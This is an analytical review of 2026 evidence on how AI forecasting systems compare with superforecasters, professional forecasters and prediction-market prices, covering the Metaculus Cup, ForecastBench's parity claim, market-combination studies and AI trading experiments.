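AI systems finished first and second in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. No AI had won before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In the spring contest, humans came first and second, and a system from the start-up Preseen came third.

Anyone can enter the Cup. Metaculus (2026) advertises the autumn edition to "forecasters new and experienced", with new questions each week and $5,000 in prizes. Most entrants don't answer many questions, which makes rankings in the full field misleading. One of Metaculus's own simple bots, running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, nominally in the top 3%. But everyone who beat it was among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so it also ranked 33rd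 in that group. Most of the people it beat had answered fewer.

The Cup ranks entrants by total points, which rewards answering more questions. Someone who averages 15 points on 35 questions earns 525, while a bot that averages 12 points on 50 questions earns 600. Entrants can also revise their forecasts while a question is open, and Metaculus's standard score averages a forecaster's accuracy over that period. A program that checks the news every hour will therefore collect points that a person who can't check as often misses.

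AI systems can also do research that few people would do for a small prize. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he compares the Cup results to exhibition matches.

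The Cup result and the professionals' narrow win are compatible, because the bots faced different opponents under different rules. In the Cup, an AI competes against individuals, many of whom forecast in their spare time. In the contest with the professionals, the bots face the combined forecast of ten people who answer nearly every question and whose scores depend only on their forecasts when the question closes. On 20 August, shortly before the Cup ended, the bot laertes was first and the bot manticAI was fifth. Both had been on the bot team that lost narrowly to the professionals in the spring.

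Luck also has more influence on who wins the Cup, which has only about fifty questions a season (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). When hundreds of people and bots compete on so few questions, the winner is usually both skilled and lucky. This applies to the humans who won earlier Cups as well as the AI that won this one. Two AI systems at the top, and five in the top ten on 20 August, are better evidence than the single win, although systems that use similar models can be lucky on the same questions.

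### How ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters

Metaculus selects its professionals in a similar way to the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, but the two groups are not the same. The main comparison of AI systems with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. ForecastBench scores AI systems on two kinds of questions.

A computer program writes the dataset questions by filling in templates with regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics, counts of armed conflicts and figures from Wikipedia. One might be whether a share price will be higher in a month than it is today. These questions usually have no crowd forecast, but there is plenty of past data, and an AI can quickly look up how often similar changes have happened. The Institute itself says language models may have an advantage on these questions.

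Market questions come from Polymarket, Metaculus and two other forecasting sites. They often concern one-off events, for which past frequencies are less helpful. But the forecasters also receive the current market price or crowd forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had demonstrably beaten that price.

The visible price also makes it harder to tell forecasters apart. Suppose the market price is 60%, and that without seeing it one forecaster would say 40% and another 80%. If each moves only a tenth of the way from the price toward their own opinion, they will say 58% and 62%, and their scores will be nearly the same. At least one model seems to have relied on the price this heavily. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding by the Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it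 saw. Equal scores on market questions could therefore mean that an AI and a superforecaster are equally good at judging events, or that both sensibly stayed close to the market price.

The superforecasters and the newest AI systems also answered different questions, which makes their scores harder to compare. The superforecasters took part in 2024, and a system released in 2026 can't fairly answer the same questions because it may have learned the outcomes in training. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for difficulty. In outline, it treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill, the question's difficulty and chance, and estimates difficulty from how other forecasters did.

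Suppose superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.10 on the 2024 questions and a new AI scores 0.09 on the 2026 questions. If a reference forecaster whose skill hasn't changed scored 0.18 in 2024 and 0.15 in 2026, the later questions were easier by 0.03. Adding that to the AI's score gives 0.12, which puts it behind the superforecasters despite its lower raw score.

This works only if the reference forecaster's skill stays constant. An old language model, for example, may do worse on recent questions because its knowledge is out of date. If ForecastBench used such a model as a reference, the new questions would look harder than they are, and newer AI systems would get too much credit. On market questions, the market's score can serve as the reference, but markets may also have become more or less accurate since 2024.

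### The July 2026 parity claim

In July 2026, the Institute announced that AI models had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Several systems had overall scores close enough to the score of the superforecasters' median forecast that chance could explain the difference, with p-values of 0.41 for the system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

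The Institute calculated these p-values with a bootstrap, which redraws the set of questions at random many times to see how much the scores depend on which questions were included. The tests are one-sided, so they count only chance results in which the superforecasters come out ahead. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still fall at least this far behind about 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's system, the figure is 14%. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, and none of the four systems had a p-value near that.

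Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no publicly named system had done before. On dataset questions, AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May, and by July 17 some ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. That leaderboard includes a system once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it enters, so the rankings mostly reflect very short-term forecasts. The Institute's analysis suggests these early rankings are fairly stable, but they leave out market questions.

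"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data don't rule out equal accuracy. That can happen even when the difference is large, if the test has few questions or noisy scores. In Metaculus's contest at the end of 2024, for example, the bot team scored −8.9, with a confidence interval that extended above zero, to 1.0, so the bots and the professionals were already statistically indistinguishable. The bots lost the next two contests by about 18 and 20 points.

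To show that two forecasters are about equally good, researchers have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If Metaculus had chosen 5 points, the spring 2026 result would have narrowly qualified, since its interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. The summer result would not have qualified, even though its average gap was smaller. The number of questions needed depends mostly on how much scores vary between questions.

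The p-values on ForecastBench are therefore weaker evidence for parity than they may seem. All four systems were behind the superforecasters overall, and we might see a p-value of 0.14 if the superforecasters were slightly better. The four results also aren't independent, because each compares an AI with the same human forecasts. Any good or bad luck the superforecasters had in 2024 would skew all four comparisons in the same direction.

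The Institute acknowledges much of this, saying that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that the rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that the wide, overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It adds that the benchmark would still be useful after parity, because AI systems may go on to exceed the superforecasters' accuracy.

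By November, some observers were making a stronger claim. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. The evidence reasonably supports "equal", but the claim that they beat top humans depends mainly on the Cup, which rewards constant attention as well as good judgment. Alexander is referring to specialized systems, and puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

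### The dispute over the human scores

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI. But several points in its reply to the parity claim can be judged on their merits.

Its main objection is that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts collected once, in July 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in, and in the Good Judgment Project's randomized experiments, teams did better than individuals. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which captures the benefit of combining independent opinions but not what the forecasters might have learned from one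 another.

People also have better tools than they did in 2024. De Neufville notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their own analysis. A superforecaster in 2026 may therefore be more accurate than the same person was in 2024, which a comparison with the old forecasts would not show. AI use also makes "human" forecasts harder to define. If Metaculus's professionals used AI for research, their near tie with the bots was partly a tie between AI alone and people assisted by AI.

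Good Judgment also criticizes the questions. The Institute's examples of market questions include whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases can settle both, so Good Judgment considers them dataset questions in effect. It says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks for which there is little data. This is a fair criticism of how broadly people interpret the parity claim, but it doesn't show that superforecasters would beat AI systems on the clients' questions. Good Judgment says it hasn't found language models to equal superforecasters in its client work, but it calls the sample small and gives no scores.

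Good Judgment cites the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 decision as an example. Its superforecasters kept their forecast of an interest rate cut at 100%, while the forecast from an AI system tested by the Financial Times fell below 90% at one point. The Fed cut rates. But when an event happens, forecasts of 100% and 90% differ by only 0.01 in Brier score, and a single decision is little evidence of who forecasts better. A forecast of 100% is also risky because it gets the worst possible score if it is wrong.

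Good Judgment's reply also cites Metaculus, where it says professionals had led "by a large margin" in every contest. That was a fair description of the first half of 2025, when the gap was around 20 points, but not of the 2026 contests, which count against Good Judgment's main objection. In those contests, the bots came within about a point of the professionals, even though the professionals made new forecasts and could discuss the questions. Both teams answered the same questions, so the comparison needed no adjustment for difficulty. The Metaculus contests can't test updating over weeks or months, since each question was open to the professionals for only three days.

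The Institute planned to add new types of questions and collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would remove the need to extrapolate from 2024. On 19 November, Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the Institute, still cited the July comparison as the evidence from ForecastBench. Good Judgment expects a repeat of the 2024 design to "merely reset the clock" on its flaws. It would prefer a continuing public contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions that decision-makers choose, over a range of time horizons. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also says that the best approach is to combine superforecasters with AI. The proposed contest could test that if it scored mixed teams separately from people and AI systems working alone.

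## Can AI forecasts improve on a market price?

Combining an AI forecast with a market price probably makes the price slightly more accurate, but no AI system alone has convincingly beaten the price in a public test. The best bots now tie with professional forecasters, but their forecasts may contain no information that traders haven't already used. An AI forecast that is less accurate than the price may still contain information that traders missed.

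### One AI system, three tests

Alur and colleagues, who work at an arm of the hedge fund Bridgewater, compared their AIA Forecaster with market prices in three tests in 2025. Two were backtests, and the third used markets that were still open.

| Questions | Number | Price's Brier score | AI's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions | 76 | 0.0965 | 0.0753 |
| "Liquid" markets, spring 2025 | 322 markets, each at five dates | 0.1106 | 0.1258 |
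| Live markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.1111 | 0.1002 |

The AI beat the market price on ForecastBench but lost to it on the liquid markets. Market depth is an obvious explanation. Polymarket is the only one of the four sites supplying ForecastBench's market questions that uses real money. Manifold uses play money, while Metaculus and INFER collect forecasts instead of trades. An AI might beat crowds like these and still lose to people with money at stake.

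But the liquid markets weren't necessarily deep. Alur and colleagues required at least 5,000 traded contracts, which can mean less than $5,000 of trading, about half the average for the House district markets that Kalshi opened in 2024. In the live test, which used the same filter, the AI was slightly more accurate than the price, but 64 markets are too few to rule out luck.

The two sets of questions also differed in ways unrelated to market depth. The ForecastBench questions dated from July 2024 and covered many subjects, including sports, while the liquid set was limited to politics, economics and technology. The AI also had the market price before it answered the ForecastBench questions. When Alur and colleagues hid the price, the AI's score worsened from 0.075 to 0.085, which roughly halved its lead.

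The price on ForecastBench may also have been out of date. Forecasters see a price recorded ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus found that these older prices scored 0.0843 across 3,175 questions, compared with 0.0767 for prices on the due date. Alur and colleagues seem to have compared their AI with the older price, so the AI may have had ten more days of news.

Chance could explain much of the reversal as well. On the same 76 questions, superforecasters led the price by about as much as the AI did, and their lead had a p-value of 0.069. On the liquid markets, the price's lead over the AI had a p-value of 0.057. That test appears to treat all 1,610 forecasts as separate questions, but the five forecasts for each market share one outcome, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The price's lead there also came from a minority of cases, since the AI beat the price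 77% of the time but its misses were large enough to make it worse on average.

Leakage, meaning information from after the forecast date, is a less likely cause, because it would have helped the AI in both backtests. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results contained leaked information. When they set the AI's forecast to 0.5 on every question that had several suspected leaks, its score on ForecastBench worsened by only 0.0007. Leakage can still make an AI look better than the market. An open-weight OpenAI model they ran on the liquid markets scored 0.1076, apparently beating the price, but leaks had affected 57% of the questions.

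Depth may therefore be part of the explanation, but these tests changed too many things at once to show how large a part.

### How a worse forecast can improve a better one

An AI can be useful even if its forecasts are less accurate than the market price. Suppose two events both happen. The market gave the first a 60% chance and the AI gave it 90%. For the second, the market gave 90% and the AI gave 50%.

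| | Market price | AI | Two-thirds price, one-third AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Second event | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Brier score | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.072 |

The AI is clearly worse than the market, but the mixture beats both. Mixing reduces the market's large error on the first event and the AI's on the second. Because squaring gives large errors much more weight, reducing them more than makes up for some loss of accuracy elsewhere.

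The best weight to put on the AI is:

(M − C) ÷ (M + A − 2C)

Here M and A are the Brier scores of the market and the AI. C is the average, across questions, of the market's error multiplied by the AI's error, where each error is the outcome minus the forecast. In the example, C is 0.045 and the best weight is 0.32. The AI should get some weight whenever C is smaller than M, which happens when its errors differ enough from the market's. If the AI repeated the price with random noise added, C would equal M on average, and the AI should get no weight.

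On the liquid markets, Alur and colleagues estimated that the best mixture of their AI's forecast and the market price gives the AI a weight of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47). The mixture scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price alone (lower is better). On the ForecastBench questions, the best weight was 0.87, but the mixture did slightly worse than the AI by itself, which isn't surprising because the AI had already seen the price.

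This is the best published evidence that an AI can improve on market prices, but the improvement may not all come from new information. Le found that prices in political markets tend to be too close to 50%. The last step of the AIA Forecaster pushes its forecasts away from 50%, so combining them with market prices would partly correct this bias even if the AI had no new information. A stricter test would compare the combined forecast with a market price that had already been pushed away from 50% by a formula.

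### Copying the price

Seeing the market price improves the forecasts of ForecastBench's own basic models, which answer the same questions twice, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared the results and found that without the price, the typical model's score was equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.235, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. With the price, it was about 0.102. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085, so the typical model's changes to the price made its forecasts less accurate.

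As mentioned earlier, Dominus found that none of 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, demonstrably beat the price. That was after a correction for running so many tests at once. Of the 527, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and two came close to beating it:

| Forecaster | Edge over the price | 95% confidence interval | Uncorrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
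| Cassi AI's May 2026 system | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |

Dominus calculates that if none of the better entries had any real edge, about two would still look this good by luck. But he argues that the uncorrected p-values are worth reporting, because other people had singled out both forecasters before he ran his tests.

That argument works better for the superforecasters than for Cassi. ForecastBench's organizers chose superforecasters as the human standard before the questions resolved, but they singled out Cassi's system from hundreds of entries because it had ranked so high on market questions. Its p-value therefore makes luck look less likely than it was. Scoring the system on new questions would be a fairer test.

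The other 442 entries also did slightly less badly than Dominus suggests. ForecastBench's scores use the market price on the due date, ten days after the price the entries were shown, whereas Dominus describes them as doing worse than the price they were shown. An entry that copied the shown price exactly would have trailed the due-date price by about 0.008 on average, so some of the 442 may have matched or improved on the price they saw. The later price is still a fair standard for systems that can search the web, since they could have looked it up.

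A forecast close to the market price does not prove that the forecaster copied it. One leading entry was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions, but the price is within five points of 0% or 100% on half of ForecastBench's market questions, and independent forecasters would often agree on those. Superforecasters used the price too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right".

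Withholding the market price from an AI doesn't make its forecast independent if the AI can look the price up. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times backtest of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which the AI did about as well as the market but no better. According to the AI's explanation of its April 2026 forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Alur and colleagues blocked the main prediction market sites to prevent this.

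The Financial Times result is what we would expect from an AI that follows the market. It provides little evidence about whether an independent AI could do better, because there are too few interest-rate decisions, and market prices for them are too accurate, for us to detect an advantage.

### Measuring what a forecast adds

Edge alone can't distinguish a forecast that copies the market price from one that adds information to it. A perfect copy has an edge of zero, so it ranks above an independent forecast that is less accurate than the price but would improve it if the two were combined. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) instead measures how much better the price and the forecast together predict outcomes than the price alone.

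The method fits two formulas to the same resolved questions. The first predicts each outcome from the market price alone, and the second uses both the price and the AI forecast. Each formula's score is the average, across questions, of the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The information added by the forecast is the second score minus the first, measured in nats.

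Suppose the price-only formula typically assigns a 60% probability to the outcome that occurs. An improvement of 0.001 nats would raise this to 60.06%, while an improvement of 0.09 nats would raise it to about 66%. A biased but informative forecaster can do well on this measure, because the formula that combines its forecasts with the price is fitted to correct the bias.

Even a useless forecast will appear to add information, because a formula with an extra input can always fit past data at least as well. With N questions, the false gain averages about 1/(2N) nats, which is 0.018 for a person who answered 28 questions and 0.002 for a model that answered 250. Vaticinus Research subtracted this amount from all the results.

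After the correction, language models added an average of 0.0012 nats across about 371,000 forecasts in 25 rounds of ForecastBench from July 2024 to May 2026. Newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters added 0.091 nats, about 75 times as much.

The same data support the earlier point about copying. In 46 pairs of tests that differed only in whether the model saw the market price, seeing it improved the models' Brier scores, but the information they added beyond the price stayed close to zero, so the improvement came from the market.

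The human figure is much less certain than the one for models. It comes from 23 superforecasters who answered 56 questions between them in a single round in July 2024. When Vaticinus Research scored the models on the same questions, the superforecasters were ahead by 0.087 nats, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.177, so their true advantage could be tiny or about twice the estimate.

Old prices may also have exaggerated how much the superforecasters added to the market price. Vaticinus Research gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on those 56 questions, whereas Dominus, using due-date prices, gives 0.100 on what must be nearly the same set. The scores probably differ because Vaticinus used prices from ten days before the due date. Superforecasters could read the news in those ten days, while many of the models had no access to news. Some of what the superforecasters seemed to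 add may therefore have been news that traders also knew by the due date.

The result for models is narrower than the preprint's title suggests, because most of them were standard models answering a fixed prompt. Outside teams also entered systems that do their own research. These added 0.0040 nats on average, but the advantage almost disappears without their best round. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the one-third weight that Alur and colleagues found for an AI that chooses its own searches. Both results are consistent with Vaticinus Research's hypothesis that an AI needs research, and not just a better underlying model, to improve on a price.

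Vaticinus develops forecasting systems, and its preprint names no individual authors. However, the preprint uses public data, and Vaticinus says it has released its code, so others can check the calculations. Vaticinus calls the market prices liquid, although they include Manifold's play-money prices and Metaculus's crowd forecasts. It says models might contribute more in thinner markets.

### AI systems that trade

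Trading seems to offer a simpler test, since an AI that knows more than the market should make money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model saw current prices and its own holdings, could search the web, and decided whether to trade. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

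The same models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket, but this doesn't show that Polymarket's prices were easier to beat, because the two tests differed. The Polymarket test lasted four weeks, and the models could search the whole exchange, while on Kalshi they were limited to a fixed list of 29 series of markets. The models also traded less on Polymarket, and one never traded, so its return of zero made the average loss smaller.

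Trading costs can produce large losses even when the forecasts are as good as the price. Say a model buys a contract at 50 cents and later sells it at 48 cents, the best price on offer. Kalshi charges about 1.75 cents per trade, so the model loses about 5.5 cents, or 11% of the purchase price. The models made between 129 and 886 Kalshi trades each, and their instructions allowed them to bet on short-term price movements as well as on outcomes. The results are therefore good evidence that these models were poor traders, but weaker evidence about their forecasts.

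The result also depends on when the experiment ends. An early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February but down 20.0% by 9 March. A high win rate didn't guarantee a profit either. On Polymarket, the same model won 71% of the bets it held until the question resolved but lost 1.85% overall.

### Why profit and accuracy come apart

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out how profit relates to accuracy. Suppose a trader buys contracts in proportion to the gap between their forecast and the price, at two contracts for every full dollar of difference. On a yes-or-no question, the result is:

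profit = edge + (forecast − price)² − trading costs

The middle term adds to the AI's profit when it disagrees with the market. In the earlier example, the price is 0.60, the AI says 0.80 and the true probability is 0.66. The AI's average edge is −0.016, but the squared gap is 0.04, so the AI makes an average profit of 0.024 dollars before costs. To profit before costs, the AI only has to be right that the price is too low. A profitable AI may therefore give worse probabilities than the market, which would matter to someone using the forecast to make a decision.

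Even apart from trading costs, accurate forecasters can lose money by betting on the wrong outcome when an event has several possible ones. Gu and colleagues give an example with three outcomes in which the forecaster's probabilities are better overall than the market's, but betting only on the outcome with the largest apparent mispricing loses money on average. They also report that every AI lost money on one leaderboard that turned AI forecasts into trades, although several had better accuracy scores than the market.

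Their own remedy is to spread bets across outcomes using a formula derived from the scoring rule. They tested it by having an AI trade real money on Kalshi for a month, and they report encouraging returns. But a month is a short test, and one of them works for Kalshi's research arm.

Another problem with choosing bets by the size of the disagreement is that it picks out the AI's mistakes as well as the market's. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes a trading agent that a political scientist built over a holiday break. Its top recommendation was to bet that Republicans would win both houses of Congress in 2026. The agent put the probability at 52.9%, compared with 20% in the market, but it was working from the mistaken premise that the election had already taken place.

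FutureSearch sells a more careful version of this approach. Its tool takes the busiest Kalshi markets, removes those in which insiders or specialists are likely to know more, such as sports and cryptocurrency, and ranks the rest by the gap between the AI's forecast and the market price. In a February 2026 run, the largest gap was over whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month. With two days left, the AI's forecast was 45% and the market's was 6%. A gap that large needs checking before anyone bets on it, and FutureSearch says it reads the research behind surprising forecasts. The company published the disagreements without results, so readers can't tell from them whether the AI or the market was right.

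### Stories of large profits

In July 2026, Alexander reported much larger gains. One start-up founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said that their AI was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes them, but he reports only what they told him, not audited accounts.

If the first claim is true and the founder added no other money, the account grew about 57,000-fold. With fair bets, the chance of that is at most 1 in 57,000, no matter how the trader sizes them. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless tens of thousands of people tried something similar.

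The advantage may have come from volume and speed rather than better judgment about difficult questions. Alexander points out that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person might spend hours finding one mispriced contract and then be able to invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. Speed also helps because the first trader to read an announcement can buy at the old price. These abilities can make prices more accurate, but a forecasting tournament wouldn't reward them in the same way.

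The growth rate also depended on starting small. Someone with $35 can multiply their money by exploiting errors too small to interest a fund. When Alexander asked whether the AI could repeat that growth, the founder said no, because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and competitors with similar systems had arrived.

Survivorship bias makes such stories harder to interpret, because founders whose AI lost money have little reason to talk about it at a conference. If 100 traders each bought 30 unrelated contracts at 97 cents, and every contract really had a 97% chance of paying out, about 40 traders would win every bet and seem to have an excellent system, even though none of them knew more than the market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn about this kind of profit from near-certain events. The doubt applies especially to the claim about beating the stock market, since so many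 funds and traders try to do it.

A company could make its claim much more convincing by publishing every forecast, with the market price at the time, before the outcome is known. Others could then calculate its edge over the market without knowing how much it bet or when it sold.

### Does the advantage depend on trading volume?

If thin markets are easier for AI to beat, its edge should shrink as trading volume rises. No study published in 2026 appears to have tested this directly by sorting one AI system's edge by trading volume, although the data in several studies would allow it. The two backtests by Alur and colleagues differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of volume. The Kalshi and Polymarket results from Zhang and colleagues compare exchanges and trading rules, not thin and deep markets.

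The nearest substitute is to sort questions by how uncertain the price was. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. The difference in Brier score was 0.035 for the average entry and 0.013 for the 90 strongest. But a price near 50% doesn't show that a market is thin, since a heavily traded market on a football match can have one too. The pattern may only mean that a forecaster has little to gain, and much to lose, by disagreeing with a price of 98%.

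Commercial incentives may help explain the gap in the evidence. FutureSearch starts with the busiest markets partly because its users need to be able to trade there, and small markets offer little profit.

A useful study would have one AI make forecasts on the same day for markets with very different trading volumes, without showing it the prices, and compare each forecast with the market price at that moment. It would also have to compare questions of similar difficulty.

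## How do AI forecasts do on niche questions that no crowd has studied?

On niche questions, AI forecasts clearly beat a simple base rate (the frequency of similar events), but few studies have compared them with forecasts by people who know the subject. Without a market price or tournament forecast for comparison, almost any sensible AI forecast can look successful.

Suppose a company needs a regulator to approve a permit by June, and its manager plans as if approval were certain. That is equivalent to a 100% forecast. If the regulator approves 40% of such permits on time, forecasting 100% each time gives an average Brier score of 0.60. A clerk who checks a spreadsheet of past decisions would forecast 40% and average 0.24. A lawyer who files these applications every month might do better still, because she has heard that the official handling the case is about to resign. An AI forecast can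 be far better than the manager's assumption but no better than the clerk's forecast, or better than the clerk's but worse than the lawyer's.

### Cheap research and scarce sources

AI has an obvious advantage in cost. Alexander tried FutureSearch's system on a little-studied question, whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040, which is the goal of a new philanthropic project. The system forecast a 7% chance in five minutes for $8, citing 212 sources. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would have needed weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. The three forecasts are close, but they could all be wrong, and nobody can score them until 2040.

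At $8, people can get forecasts on questions that no market or tournament would list. Mantic, the start-up behind the manticAI bot, reports in Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) that the major prediction markets cover only about 1,000 interesting global issues. About 848,000 numerical questions resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026. Mantic removed duplicates, then sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices, then trivia such as video views, which left about 3,900.

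An AI's research doesn't help if nobody has written about the subject, and even if someone has, the AI may not be able to reach the information. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that most AI agents struggled with long PDF documents and with websites that require filling in a form or clicking to load data. The agents usually coped because most facts appear in several places. But an obscure fact may appear only in a database that the agent can't search, while a specialist would know how to search it or whom to call.

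### Questions written by machine

To test AI on neglected questions, someone first has to write them. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch automated the writing, and their system produced the pool of 1,499 questions that Liptay and colleagues later used.

The system started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. For each text, an AI agent searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions, and another agent specified exactly what would count as a yes. Other agents then rejected questions that were too easy, ambiguous or hard to check. About one in nine of the 14,073 candidates remained. One asked whether electric cars would make up at least 6.5% of Italy's new registrations in November 2025, and another asked whether Bulgaria would have eight new F-16 fighters by the end of the year. Not all of the questions were neglected. One asked whether US regulators would approve an eye drug,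 and investors in the drug's maker had good reason to study that question.

In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the outcomes, and Claude Opus 4.5 resolved the cases where their answers differed. An expert checked 100 questions by hand and found four mistakes. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions had no valid answer and needed annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions judged 8% to be flawed and another 17% to be trivial or uninteresting.

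The Gemini agents that looked up the outcomes probably made mistakes most often on the most obscure questions. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it hasn't happened. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the US Treasury hasn't added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, and the agents got that question wrong. Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster in the test, and it may have scored slightly higher because it shared the agents' blind spots.

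The table compares the models' scores with two constant forecasts, which I calculated from the outcomes. About 29% of the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Always 29% | 0.207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 |

Every model beat a constant forecast of the base rate, which someone could have guessed in advance because about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes. Gemini 3 Pro beat the constant forecast by 0.073, more than twice the margin of the Claude models that Li and colleagues tested without web search, although the questions were different.

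Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, it almost never happens within three months. The models don't seem to have fully learned this kind of pattern, because their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, while only 29% of the events happened. A slightly better rule, with one base rate for announced plans and another for everything else, would have scored better than 0.207. Nobody has measured how much of the AI's lead would remain against that rule.

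More research seemed to help. Agents first broke each of 500 questions into three to five smaller ones and researched each one. Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, which suggests that ordinary searches had missed useful public information. However, the agents did the extra research two days later, so some of the improvement could have come from more recent news.

The study included no human forecasts, so it can't show how the models compare with specialists. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.134 would make it a poor substitute for sanctions lawyers and car-market analysts if they would have scored 0.10 on questions in their fields, but a better and far cheaper forecaster if they would have scored 0.16. Recruiting specialists would be expensive, since even looking up an outcome took the human checker an average of 13 minutes. But they wouldn't need to answer all 1,499 questions. A few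 hundred, each matched to a specialist in its field, would be enough to reveal a large difference.

### Are obscure events easier to predict?

Li and colleagues provide some evidence on whether models do better on obscure events than on prominent ones. They divided their 3,000 Polymarket questions into thirds by trading volume. On questions that resolved after the mid-2025 cutoff, the four Claude models scored between 0.005 and 0.019 worse on the most traded third than on the least traded third. On those that resolved before 2025, the models did slightly better on the most traded third, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because the models remembered prominent events from their training data.

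This doesn't show that AI has an advantage on obscure questions. The models had no web search, and the study didn't compare them with the market price, so the prominent questions may have been harder for everyone. The gaps are also small. Judging by the confidence intervals for the full sample, the scores for any two of the three volume groups would have to differ by about 0.024 for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The models did best on the middle group, so their scores didn't steadily worsen as volume rose. Even the least traded questions had a market, unlike most of the questions a company or charity might ask.

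The finding is more useful as a warning about backtests. If a model remembers prominent events better than obscure ones, a test on old questions will overstate its skill on heavily traded questions. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that AI does relatively badly on questions that few people follow.

### 100,000 forecasts and 1,000 results

AI forecasts cost little to make, so a developer can produce an impressive number of them without showing that they are accurate. In November 2026, Mantic published 100,000 forecasts of the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. For each of 50 economic and geopolitical scenarios, it forecast both measures for about 500 companies twice, once assuming that the scenario happens and once assuming that it doesn't.

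At least half of these forecasts can never be scored, because each pair has one forecast for if a scenario happens and one for if it doesn't, and only one of those will occur. The rest will be compared with the same 1,000 or so numbers, one revenue figure and one earnings figure per company, so fifty forecasts of one company's revenue are checked against a single outcome. Users probably care most about the difference between a company's two forecasts for a scenario, since it estimates how much the scenario matters, but nobody will ever observe both results.

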